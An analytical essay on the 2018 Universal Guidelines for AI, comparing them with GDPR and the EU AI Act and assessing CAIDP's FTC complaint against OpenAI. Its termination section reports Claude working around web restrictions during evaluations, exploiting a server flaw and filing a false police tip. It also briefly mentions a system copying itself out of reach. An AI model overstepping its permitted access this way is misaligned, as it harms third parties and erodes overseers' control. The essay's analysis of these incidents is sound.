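# The Universal Guidelines for AI and how the Center for AI and Digital Policy uses them

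## What are the Universal Guidelines for AI, and who wrote them?

The Universal Guidelines for AI are twelve principles for the design and use of artificial intelligence. The Public Voice, a coalition of civil society groups, released them in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The guidelines give individuals two rights concerning automated decisions, place eight obligations on the institutions behind AI systems, and prohibit two practices. They are a declaration with no legal force. Supporters often call them the UGAI.

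The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, circulated the draft, collected signatures and announced the result. EPIC was founded in 1994, according to its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018), submitted to the US National Science Foundation. In 1996 it set up the Public Voice to involve the public in decisions about the future of the internet, according to Kanteron Systems' *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The published Guidelines list no author, but Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer who was then EPIC's president, helped draft them.

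### From Madrid to Brussels

The officials who enforce data protection law around the world held their fortieth annual international conference in Brussels from 23 to 25 October 2018. On the first day, the Public Voice held its own symposium, "AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights". EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reports that Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversaw how EU institutions handle personal data, endorsed the Guidelines there. The announcement places the launch "at the data protection commissioners conference", which slightly overstates the connection, since the commissioners did not adopt the text.

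The coalition had followed the same plan nine years earlier. In November 2009, just before that year's commissioners' conference, it gathered almost two hundred people in Madrid, according to *Declaration on Global Privacy Standards* by EDRi, a European digital rights network and coalition member. The meeting closed with the Madrid Privacy Declaration. *Madrid Declaration* (Zimmer, 2009) reproduces all ten of its points. They include a call for a moratorium on new mass surveillance systems, such as facial recognition, and an appeal to countries without an independent data protection authority to create one. Zimmer, a privacy scholar, asked to join the signatories and later signed the Guidelines as well.

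CSISAC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which invited signatures six days before the Brussels launch, called the Madrid text the "main reference document" for the new one. (CSISAC represents civil society at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the OECD.) The clearest borrowing is from the first Madrid point, which backs "fair information practices". Under this old template of data protection law, whoever collects personal information takes on duties, and the person it describes gains rights. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018), the commentary released with the Guidelines, traces their division between institutions' obligations and individuals' rights to this template. It also finds the elements of the transparency principle in the US Privacy Act of 1974, the Council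 of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and the General Data Protection Regulation that replaced it.

EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a draft dated 9 October with an address for comments, already has twelve principles, but the drafters strengthened some provisions and weakened others over the next two weeks. They added a duty to evaluate a system before deploying it, and a duty to implement safety controls where the draft had required only an assessment of the dangers. They also added funders to the institutions that bear primary responsibility. But they changed "bias" to "unfair bias", narrowed the ban on government scores to general-purpose scores, and removed both a requirement that decisions be replicable and a sentence that barred using data beyond the purpose of its collection. The last cut is surprising because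 limits on reuse are among the oldest rules in data protection.

### The twelve principles

The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the two rights first. In substance the principles are:

1. Right to Transparency: individuals may know the basis of an AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques that produced it.
2. Right to Human Determination: individuals may have a person make the final determination.
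3. Identification Obligation: the public must know which institution is responsible for an AI system.
4. Fairness Obligation: institutions must keep their systems free of unfair bias and of impermissible discrimination.
5. Assessment and Accountability Obligation: an institution may deploy a system only after an adequate evaluation of its purpose, benefits and risks, and must answer for the decisions it makes.
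6. Accuracy, Reliability, and Validity Obligations: institutions must ensure that decisions have all three qualities.
7. Data Quality Obligation: institutions must establish where their input data comes from and assure its quality and relevance.
8. Public Safety Obligation: institutions must assess the dangers of systems that direct or control physical devices, and put safety controls in place.
9. Cybersecurity Obligation: institutions must secure their systems against attack.
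10. Prohibition on Secret Profiling: no institution may run a system that profiles people in secret.
11. Prohibition on Unitary Scoring: no national government may give its citizens or residents a general-purpose score.
12. Termination Obligation: an institution must shut down a system if human control of it is no longer possible.

Some of these principles are weaker than they look. The second guarantees only review after the fact in some cases, though it reads as a right to have a human decide every case. The memorandum concedes that no one could insert a human decision before the automated one in a self-driving car, so in such cases it interprets the right as requiring a human to assess the outcome when the system fails. The fairness principle is also qualified. According to the memorandum, all automated systems make decisions that reflect bias, and there is "no simple answer" to which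 biases are unfair, because the evaluation often depends on context. An institution could therefore accept the principle in full and still dispute almost any particular accusation of unfairness.

The assessment principle is stricter than its one-line summary suggests. The memorandum says the principle's central purpose is to decide whether a system should exist at all, and that a project "should not move forward" if the assessment finds substantial risks. Neither document names anyone other than the institution to carry out the assessment, or sets a threshold for "substantial". In its comments to the National Science Foundation, EPIC made two further demands that are not in the twelve principles. It argued that assessment results should be public so that outsiders could spot biases the institution had missed. It also wanted institutions to validate a system again whenever they move it to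 a new setting, and to recalibrate it or make a case for ending it if it performs badly there.

### What the Guidelines cover

The memorandum limits the Universal Guidelines to AI systems "that impact the rights of people". The preamble gives decisions about employment, housing, credit, commerce and criminal sentencing as examples.

The Public Voice declined to define artificial intelligence. The memorandum calls the term "broad and imprecise", counts rule-based decision-making as well as machine learning under it, and assumes only that AI involves some degree of automated decision-making. This breadth helps campaigners who want to cite the document for many years, because a company cannot exempt itself by arguing that its product is only statistics. Even a simple points-based credit score seems to qualify. The guidelines fit less well with systems such as chatbots, whose main output is text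 rather than a decision about somebody. *Bridging the intention-action gap in the Universal Guidelines on AI* (2023), a sympathetic commentary, praised the principles as comprehensive in intention but noted that they came from the early days of the field, well before the rush to adopt generative AI.

The duties apply to "institutions", meaning the public and private bodies that develop and deploy AI systems. The drafters preferred this word to "organizations" because it suggested permanence and they wanted the obligations to be ongoing. The exception is the ban on unitary scoring, which applies only to national governments.

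### Who endorsed them, and what that means

At the launch, EPIC counted more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries as endorsers. They included the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. By 25 October, EPIC (2018) counted over 200 individuals and 50 organisations. Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* gives totals of more than 250 experts and 60 organisations, from 40 countries, for roughly the first six months. Rotenberg went on to found the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), whose fifth-anniversary page, *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023), lists more than 300 individuals and 76 organisations as endorsers from 2018.

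Several signatories are well known, including Shoshana Zuboff, Joy Buolamwini, Bruce Schneier and Helen Nissenbaum, as well as Cathy O'Neil and Frank Pasquale, whose books on algorithms the memorandum cites. But "experts" describes the full list only loosely. EPIC opened the sign-on page to anyone who agreed, and the names include an undergraduate, a retired philosopher and someone who gave their affiliation as "Public Supporter". John Podesta, the former White House adviser, appears twice. One of the 76 entries for organisations is a string of random characters, listed as from Fiji. The totals only count completed forms, so the well-known names are better evidence of support.

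Signatories state their support for the Guidelines but do not promise to audit their systems, report on their compliance or submit to anyone's review, and the Guidelines create no body that could check. The lack of obligations matters most for the companies on the list, such as the staffing firm Adecco, since they could be "institutions" with duties under the text they signed. When CAIDP reopened the declaration in 2023, it again asked only for signatures. More than a hundred individuals had signed by mid-November, at least sixteen of whom gave CAIDP as their affiliation.

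The Guidelines do not bind any government either. The 2018 list includes the name of Mexico's education ministry, but an entry on an open web form does not show that the ministry adopted them. Buttarelli's endorsement did not commit the European Union. The drafters wanted governments to write the principles into national law and international agreements. EPIC (2018) urged US senators to do this in November 2018, after asking the National Science Foundation to adopt the Guidelines and enforce them in the research it funds.

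Governments did adopt a different text, the OECD AI Principles, which are an intergovernmental standard for trustworthy AI. The OECD's member countries and several others, including Argentina and Brazil, adopted them on 22 May 2019. The Principles are not legally binding, but a government that has adopted them has made a commitment that others can hold it to. CSISAC had planned to propose the Guidelines as a reference for the OECD's work, but the plan alone does not show that the OECD's drafters used them. Overlap between the two texts would be weak evidence, because both could draw on the same older privacy rules.

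### Were they the first human rights framework for AI?

EPIC made this claim in its launch announcement and beforehand in *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels*. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now had launched the Toronto Declaration five months earlier, on 16 May 2018. Amnesty International's *Human rights for the age of artificial intelligence* (2018) introduced it as "a declaration on human rights and artificial intelligence", and Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018) names Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation as endorsers. The drafters of the Guidelines knew of the declaration, since their memorandum lists it as a reference.

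EPIC's use of the word "first" is not justified, even though it can fairly argue that the Toronto Declaration has a narrower subject, which is its best defence. The Declaration's full text, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, concentrates on discrimination and machine learning, while the Guidelines also cover cybersecurity, physical safety and the loss of human control. But the Declaration states that many of its norms apply equally to AI in general. It is also a more thorough human rights document than the Guidelines. It starts from international human rights law, separates the duties of states from the responsibilities of companies, and devotes a section to the right to an effective remedy, which none of the Guidelines' twelve principles mentions. The Guidelines owe more to privacy law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not among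 the twenty references in the Public Voice's memorandum, although it is listed last in the copy on CAIDP's anniversary page.

### How surveys of AI principles treated them

Zeng, Lu and Huangfu's catalogue of AI principles, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), appeared within two months of the Guidelines' launch and lists them among its sources. A larger review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents with ethical principles for AI, including the Guidelines, the Toronto Declaration and the data protection commissioners' own 2018 declaration on AI.

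The review did not rank the documents, so inclusion is weak evidence of influence. It does help show which parts of theGuidelines were widely shared. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differed widely on who should be responsible. Some named developers, others designers or "industry", and the review cited the Guidelines as one of two that name "institutions". None of the review's eleven ethical categories is specifically about shutting down a system or banning government scores. This is consistent with the memorandum, which describes the Guidelines as combining well-established principles with some that earlier frameworks lacked.

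### From EPIC to CAIDP

Rotenberg left EPIC in 2020 and founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) the same year. It began inside the Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston policy organisation. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy* cites the institute's announcement of 1 July 2020. By December, CAIDP had published its first review of national AI policies, covering 30 countries. Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP Publishes "Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values"* still listed Rotenberg as director of the centre "at the Michael Dukakis Institute". CAIDP is now an independent non-profit in Washington and has had US charitable status since December 2021.

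The Guidelines predate CAIDP by two years, so CAIDP did not issue them, although the 2023 commentary on them describes them as "from the CAIDP". The confusion is understandable because Rotenberg helped draft them, and three other members of CAIDP's current board (Pablo Molina, Lorraine Kisselburgh and Doaa Abu-Elyounes) signed them in 2018, as did several CAIDP donors.

CAIDP's *About the Center for AI and Digital Policy* lists three goals. The first is to "Promote the Universal Guidelines for AI". The second is to monitor how countries implement the OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, both of which governments have agreed to. The third is to support new legal frameworks such as the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. CAIDP can only promote the Guidelines, not monitor their implementation, because no government has agreed to them.

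## What do the rules on transparency, secret profiling and termination require?

The Guidelines contain only a sentence or two on each of these rules, so anyone applying them has to look elsewhere for detail. The most useful sources are the memorandum, the draft of 9 October 2018 and the comments EPIC sent to the National Science Foundation three days after the launch. Binding laws on the same subjects also help because they cover questions the drafters left open.

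### Transparency and human determination

The first principle entitles people to "the factors, the logic, and techniques" behind a decision, but the Public Voice does not define these terms. For a lender's model, the factors would presumably be inputs such as income and past debts. The logic would be how the model weighs them, and the techniques would be the kind of model, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

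According to the memorandum, the aim is independent accountability for automated decisions, especially those that go against someone. The Public Voice concedes there that an individual may be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision, but insists that the institution must still ensure "that such an explanation is possible". The two statements are consistent if the explanation can go to an auditor or a court that understands it. The drafters never specified how good the explanation must be, which is a weakness because a printout of a neural network's weights is a complete account of how it turns inputs into results but is useless to almost every reader.

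The drafters did not change the wording of this right after 9 October, but they made one related change in the preamble. The Public Voice had listed fairness, accountability and democracy as the rights at stake, and the final text replaces democracy with transparency. EPIC then extended the right, in comments signed by Rotenberg and Kisselburgh, to cover the data and the "human agents" behind an outcome. It also argued that institutions owe transparency to the public as well as to people who complain of a specific harm. Knowing the human agents would matter in practice because a model may only produce a score, and some person chose the cut-off below which applicants fail. But the signatories endorsed a text without this addition.

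The right to "a final determination made by a person" also survived from the draft unchanged. It makes an explanation more useful, because someone who learns that a decision rests on a mistake needs a person who can correct it. EPIC's comments describe human determination as a form of redress and a way to keep people accountable for their automated decisions.

### A refused loan under the Guidelines and EU law

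Suppose a bank in Vienna refuses Ana a loan. A credit agency's model rated her likely to default, and a loan officer who saw only the score confirmed the refusal.

Under the Guidelines, Ana can ask what counted against her. The bank replies that the agency uses a neural network with 400 inputs, and that her two recent changes of address counted against her most. She cannot check the network, but she can point out that she moved only once. EPIC warned about this kind of error, saying that one incorrect item traded between data brokers can affect a person's chances of getting a job, credit or affordable health insurance.

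Ana then asks for a human determination, and the bank answers that the loan officer has already made one. The wording of the principle does not settle the dispute, because it sets no standard for the reviewer's time, knowledge or power to overrule the model. A clerk who confirms every score arguably complies. The memorandum supports Ana's position, because its purpose is to keep individuals responsible for automated decisions, and a person who never considers the case can hardly be responsible for it.

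The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a more developed answer. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender may still automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, but the applicant can then demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 22 would probably cover Ana's case even though her bank's officer took part, because the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023 that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

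She could also use Article 15 to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The same court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the explanation must be intelligible to the person who asked, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The binding rule is stricter than the Guidelines on this point.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026). An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It still had to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament and the Commission,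 White reported a day later in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. For now, Ana can rely on the existing article.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is a closer match for the first principle. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. People who believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human is involved in the decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, so the loan officer's signature would not remove Ana's right to an explanation. But the article does not give her a right to a new decision or entitle her to learn the techniques used.

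It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to delay the rules for some high-risk uses, including loan assessment, until December 2027. The delay became law in July 2026 through a separate AI Omnibus, which moved the requirements for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. But the legal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so going by the text, it has applied since August.

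A bank could reply that the rule classifying loan models as high-risk is also in the postponed part. It could add that the Act covers a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that bought its model in 2026 and left it unchanged might therefore never owe Ana an explanation under the Act. The Guidelines contain no such dates or exemptions, but they are not binding.

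### Secret profiling

The draft barred institutions from keeping "a secret profile on an individual", while the final text bars them from keeping "a secret profiling system". According to the memorandum, the ban follows from the duty to tell the public which institution is responsible for an AI system. It is meant to prevent an institution from knowing a great deal about people who know nothing about it, and to make independent accountability possible.

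The new wording is wider in that an institution breaks the rule as soon as it establishes the system, so a critic no longer has to find a file on a particular person. The ban would also cover software that sorts people into groups without keeping a profile of each. It resembles a 1973 proposal by a US government advisory committee that the existence of a system of personal records should never be secret.

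In another respect, the change weakened the rule. Suppose Ana's bank also bought a record of her web browsing from a data broker, and its privacy notice mentions only that it "may profile applicants using information from partners". Ana doesn't know the bank holds this profile, so the draft would have banned it. The final text arguably does not, because the bank has disclosed that it runs a profiling system. The new wording also seems not to cover a dossier that an official compiles by hand on one person.

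The GDPR closes much of this gap. A company that obtains personal data from someone else must normally inform the person within a month and disclose the source, and Ana can ask for a copy of what the bank holds. But the GDPR has exceptions, and EU countries can restrict these rights for purposes such as criminal investigations. Principle 10 has no exceptions, so read literally, it would forbid a covert police intelligence database, and perhaps a fraud-detection system that a bank hides from fraudsters. A government could hardly adopt it in that form, and the drafters did not say which exceptions they would accept.

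### Unitary scoring

The draft's ban on government scores was titled "Prohibition on National Scoring" and covered any "score on its citizens or residents". That could have outlawed a tax authority's estimate of who is likely to cheat, or even the marks in a national exam. The final text bans only "a general-purpose score", so it covers neither.

This correction was sensible, but the rule allows a government to run a dozen separate scores, each with its own stated purpose, even if together they affect a person's life as much as a single score would. The rule also doesn't cover cities and provinces, which could score their residents for every purpose at once.

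The memorandum explains why companies are exempt. The drafters feared a single number that would fix in advance how a person fares "across multiple domains of human activity". They saw some risk that companies would produce such scores too, but thought competition and regulation could conceivably keep those scores in check. They saw "not even the possibility of counterbalance" to a government score.

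Neither half of this argument is very strong. Competition does little for Ana because the credit agency's customers are the lenders, and she cannot switch to an agency with a fairer model. Courts and elections can restrain a government, at least in a democracy. The better argument is that a government has powers over people that no company has, and that people cannot easily leave its territory.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also banned social scoring only by or on behalf of public authorities, but the final Article 5 covers private companies as well. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, and the AI Omnibus did not postpone it. The article bans systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified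 or disproportionate to the behaviour.

So the Act covers more scorers than principle 11 does but requires proof of harmful treatment. The Guidelines prohibit a government from keeping a general-purpose score, even one it has never used against anybody. If Ana lost a flat because of a private score based on her social life, she might have a case under the Act, but principle 11 would not help her.

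### Termination

The Termination Obligation applies only once human control of a system "is no longer possible". The draft applied it if the institution "will lose control of the system". The memorandum adds little beyond calling the rule "the ultimate statement of accountability" and noting that it presumes systems must remain within human control.

Most obviously, the change delays the duty. The draft required an institution to act when it could see that it was about to lose control, whereas the final text lets it wait until control has become impossible. That is a strict condition, and an unsupervised system does not meet it as long as somebody could step in.

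The change also affects whose control counts. If criminals hijacked a company's AI system, the draft would have required termination because the company had lost control of it. The final wording arguably would not, because the criminals are human and so human control is still possible. The drafters can hardly have intended this result. The cybersecurity principle covers part of the problem but does not require the company to shut the system down.

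A more serious difficulty is that shutting down a system is a way of controlling it. If human control is impossible, then so is termination, and the duty to terminate begins when no one can fulfil it. The rule makes sense only if "control" has a narrower meaning, such as the ability to direct what the system does. An operator may be unable to correct a malfunctioning trading program but still be able to cut its power. The rule is useful in such cases, but not against a system that has copied itself to machines its operator cannot reach.

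A defender of the Guidelines can reply that other principles are meant to apply earlier. Principle 5 allows deployment only after an adequate evaluation, and the memorandum extends assessment into the period of deployment. Principle 8 requires safety controls, which could include an off switch. The drafters added both requirements in the same revision that delayed the termination duty, so the final text may be as cautious overall as the draft. But principle 8 covers only systems that "direct or control physical devices". For an AI agent that works entirely online, this reply depends on principle 5 alone, under which the institution evaluates its own system.

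EPIC addressed part of this problem in its comments of 26 October 2018, where it called for research into how much autonomy is appropriate for a given use and into assessment tools "to determine loss of autonomy", by which it apparently meant loss of human control. Without such tools, an institution could breach the rule for months and not know it.

The comments also apply the duty to "decision-making or decision-support systems", and in employment to those that an assessment has found "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory". One of EPIC's examples is Amazon's recruiting software, which was biased against women. This is a different rule, because a biased hiring program is usually under complete human control and the reason to end it is that it works badly. The broader reading would make the obligation far more useful, and it matters for CAIDP, which later cited the termination obligation against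 OpenAI. But the comments, which Rotenberg signed, are evidence only of what one drafter wanted, and the word "discriminatory" does not appear in principle 12.

### Legal duties to stop an AI system

The AI Act comes closer to EPIC's reading than to the text of principle 12. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Both duties apply even if the system is still under control. Article 14 also addresses the difficulty of stopping a system that is already out of control, by requiring designers to build in a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

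All three articles are in the postponed part of the Act. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as loan assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products. The exemption for older systems also applies, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act's duties are better designed than the Termination Obligation, but they do not require anyone to switch off a system until those dates.

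### Would Anthropic have had to terminate Claude?

Recent incidents are a good test of the obligation. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four categories: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

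In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to "persistence", its word for working around a restriction instead of stopping.

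The following is the author's own application of the Guidelines, not a finding by CAIDP or Anthropic. Under the final wording, the incidents would not have triggered the termination duty, because Claude's operators could still stop it even though it did things they had not intended. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and began to modify Claude's training. It responded similarly to earlier, more serious incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes pauses and security conditions for the teams involved, and adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is stopping".

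The answer is less certain under the draft wording. A critic could argue that a developer "will lose control of" a model that repeatedly works around restrictions. A few incidents with little effect are weak evidence for that prediction, but under the draft Anthropic would still have had to consider it. On EPIC's broader reading, there is a case for ending the faulty evaluation set-up, which Anthropic partly did by removing web access, but a much weaker case for ending Claude itself. The Guidelines do not define "system", so it is unclear which of the two an institution would have to terminate.

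The incidents do support EPIC's call for better detection. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude submitted the tip. A duty that begins when an institution loses control of a system is of little use if the institution learns of the loss months later.

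The earlier safeguards would not have helped much either. Principle 8 does not apply, because Claude was filling in web forms, not controlling a physical device. Principle 5 requires an evaluation before deployment, but some of these incidents happened during evaluations. The Guidelines treat testing as the remedy for dangerous systems and have no rule for keeping the tests safe.

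## How does CAIDP use the Guidelines in complaints?

CAIDP has tried to give the Guidelines some legal effect through the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In its complaint *In the Matter of OpenAI* (30 March 2023), CAIDP asked the agency to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. It argued that the Guidelines were a public policy the FTC could weigh against the company. This argument is weak, but most of the complaint doesn't depend on it.

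### What Section 5 allows

Anyone may send the FTC a complaint about a company. The sender does not become a party to a case, and the agency does not have to act. If it investigates and has "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, it can bring a case through its own administrative process or in court.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

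CAIDP's complaint cites a March 2023 incident in which ChatGPT displayed some users' private chat histories to other users. The users whose histories were exposed could not have avoided this because they did not know about the fault, and nobody benefited from it. Under the test, the FTC would mainly have had to decide whether the injury was substantial.

The Act also allows the FTC to consider "established public policies as evidence" of unfairness, alongside all other evidence, but these policies "may not serve as a primary basis" for its decision. The Guidelines could therefore, at most, support an unfairness claim that already rests on injury. They have no role under this provision in a deception claim.

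Congress set this limit because of how the FTC had used public policy. In 1964 the FTC adopted a test for unfairness in which one factor was whether a practice offended public policy as found in "statutes, the common law, or otherwise", according to a speech published by the FTC (2003). In the 1970s it began to use its power over unfairness to legislate against whatever it saw as violations of public policy. The speaker called this a misuse that caused "consternation in Congress". The FTC narrowed its approach in a 1980 policy statement, and Congress wrote the present limit into the Act in 1994.

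### The complaint against OpenAI

CAIDP filed its complaint about two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on GPT-4. Rotenberg signed the 46-page complaint as general counsel. It describes GPT-4 as "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety".

The Guidelines first appear in a section on public policy, after the OECD AI Principles. CAIDP quotes five of the twelve principles, those on transparency, fairness, assessment and accountability, accuracy, and termination. It then asserts in a single sentence that the Guidelines are "established public policies" within the meaning of the Act. It supports this with little more than the number of endorsers and the statement that the Guidelines "were set out at" the data protection commissioners' 2018 conference. That wording makes the Guidelines sound more official than they are, since the commissioners never adopted them.

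CAIDP's choice of principles is odd. It devotes a section of the complaint to cybersecurity and objects that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it built its training dataset, but it quotes neither the cybersecurity principle nor the data quality principle. It also leaves out the ban on secret profiling, although Rotenberg and Merve Hickok, CAIDP's research director, had warned ten days earlier that GPT-4 could "develop comprehensive profiles". That omission is easier to defend because CAIDP did not allege that OpenAI ran a secret profiling system.

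CAIDP's complaint also quotes the Termination Obligation, although it does not allege that OpenAI had lost control of GPT-4. (A footnote misnumbers the obligation as "Guideline 10", which is the profiling ban.) The complaint comes closest to alleging a loss of control when it quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that "we will lose control over our future" if AI development continues on its standard model. CAIDP concedes that existential risk is outside the FTC's legal authority.

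The factual sections do not mention the Guidelines. Much of CAIDP's best evidence there comes from OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card, which describes the model's risks and the company's safety work. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups" and "maintains a tendency to make up facts". CAIDP argues that OpenAI released the product "with full knowledge of these risks" and cannot escape responsibility by telling customers to add disclaimers.

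CAIDP judges this conduct mostly by guidance that the FTC had given businesses since 2016. For example, the agency had told them to test algorithms for discrimination before and after putting them to use, and not to exaggerate what their products could do. Relying on this guidance was sensible because an agency is more likely to be persuaded by its own advice than by a civil society declaration.

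If CAIDP had applied its five principles one by one, the results would have been mixed. The transparency principle entitles people to know the basis of a decision about them, but CAIDP complained that OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, training data and methods. The accuracy principle is also about "decisions", and GPT-4 mostly produces text.

The assessment principle fits the OpenAI complaint best. OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4 before releasing it, and the principle does not require the independent assessment that CAIDP said was missing. But according to the Public Voice's memorandum, a project should not go ahead if the assessment finds substantial risks, and OpenAI had just published a long list of risks. CAIDP could have argued that OpenAI's own evaluation obliged the company to wait, but it never did.

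The Guidelines return only in the request for relief. CAIDP asks the FTC to find that the release of GPT-4 violated Section 5, the agency's guidance, the norms that the US government "has formally endorsed", and the Guidelines, which experts and scientific societies "have recommended". It also urges the FTC to:

- halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI;
- require independent assessment of GPT products before future deployment and throughout their life;
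- require OpenAI to comply with the FTC's guidance on AI before deploying GPT any further;
- set up a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4;
- start writing rules that set baseline standards for generative AI products.

None of these remedies would require OpenAI to comply with the Guidelines.

### Are the Guidelines "established public policies"?

CAIDP overstates the rule it relies on. It writes that the FTC "is expected to consider" established public policies, but under the statute, quoted in CAIDP's own note 143, the FTC "may consider" them and cannot make them the primary basis for a decision. The FTC could therefore agree that the Guidelines count as established public policy and still decline to consider them.

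It is doubtful that the Guidelines qualify as established policy. In CAIDP's favour, the Act does not define "established" or say that a policy must come from a government, and the "or otherwise" in the 1964 test left room for other sources. The Guidelines also had hundreds of endorsers, and parts of them restate older law, such as the US Privacy Act of 1974. CAIDP could have presented them as a summary of policies that legislatures had already established. But then the legislation would be the real evidence, and it would not support the newer principles, such as the Termination Obligation.

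The case against treating the Guidelines as public policy is stronger. In ordinary usage, a public policy is one that a public authority has adopted. The 1964 wording also predates Congress's intervention, which came because the FTC had been interpreting public policy too broadly. In its 1980 statement, the agency said that any policy it relies on heavily should appear in formal sources such as statutes, court decisions or the Constitution.

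There is also a practical objection to counting a declaration by campaigners as established policy. Any coalition could then write a policy, collect signatures and cite it against a company, and industry groups could do the same in a company's defence. Rotenberg helped draft the Guidelines and then signed the complaint that called them established policy. CAIDP concedes much of the point in its request for relief, which separates what the government "has formally endorsed" from what experts "have recommended".

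In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (Tjoflat, 2018), a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, reviewed an FTC order against a company with allegedly inadequate data security. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018) quotes the court as holding that the FTC must find its standards of unfairness in "clear and well-established" policies expressed in the Constitution, statutes or the common law. The Guidelines are in none of these, so the decision seemed for a time to settle the matter.

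Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling meant. *For LabMD, the Devil Is in the Not-So-Well Specified Details* (Manne, Hurwitz and Stout, 2018) compared it to a Rorschach test. One commentator cited in the paper saw a long-awaited rebuke to the FTC, another saw a disturbing return to enforcement based on public policy, and two others saw a narrow decision that did the agency little harm.

According to Casemine's commentary on a later case against the payment company Corpay, the same court has since treated the LabMD passage as dictum, a remark that does not bind later courts, and found it inconsistent with the text of the Act. On this view, the FTC can prove unfairness through injury alone, without an established policy. That helps complainants in general, but it makes the status of the Guidelines less important and does not show that they are established policy.

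The FTC's own practice suggests a more modest use for the Guidelines. In its LabMD brief, the FTC (2017) argued that established public policies supported its reading of "substantial injury", under which the unauthorised release of medical data is itself a harm. An advocate could similarly cite the Guidelines to argue that people suffer a real injury when a company refuses to explain a decision about them. The Guidelines would still be weaker evidence than a statute, but the Act allows them to be used this way.

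CAIDP's complaint states the unfairness test twice but never applies its three parts to GPT-4, leaving the FTC to build a case from the facts. This is a bigger flaw than the claim about the Guidelines, because public policy can only reinforce a showing of injury.

### How other complaints cite them

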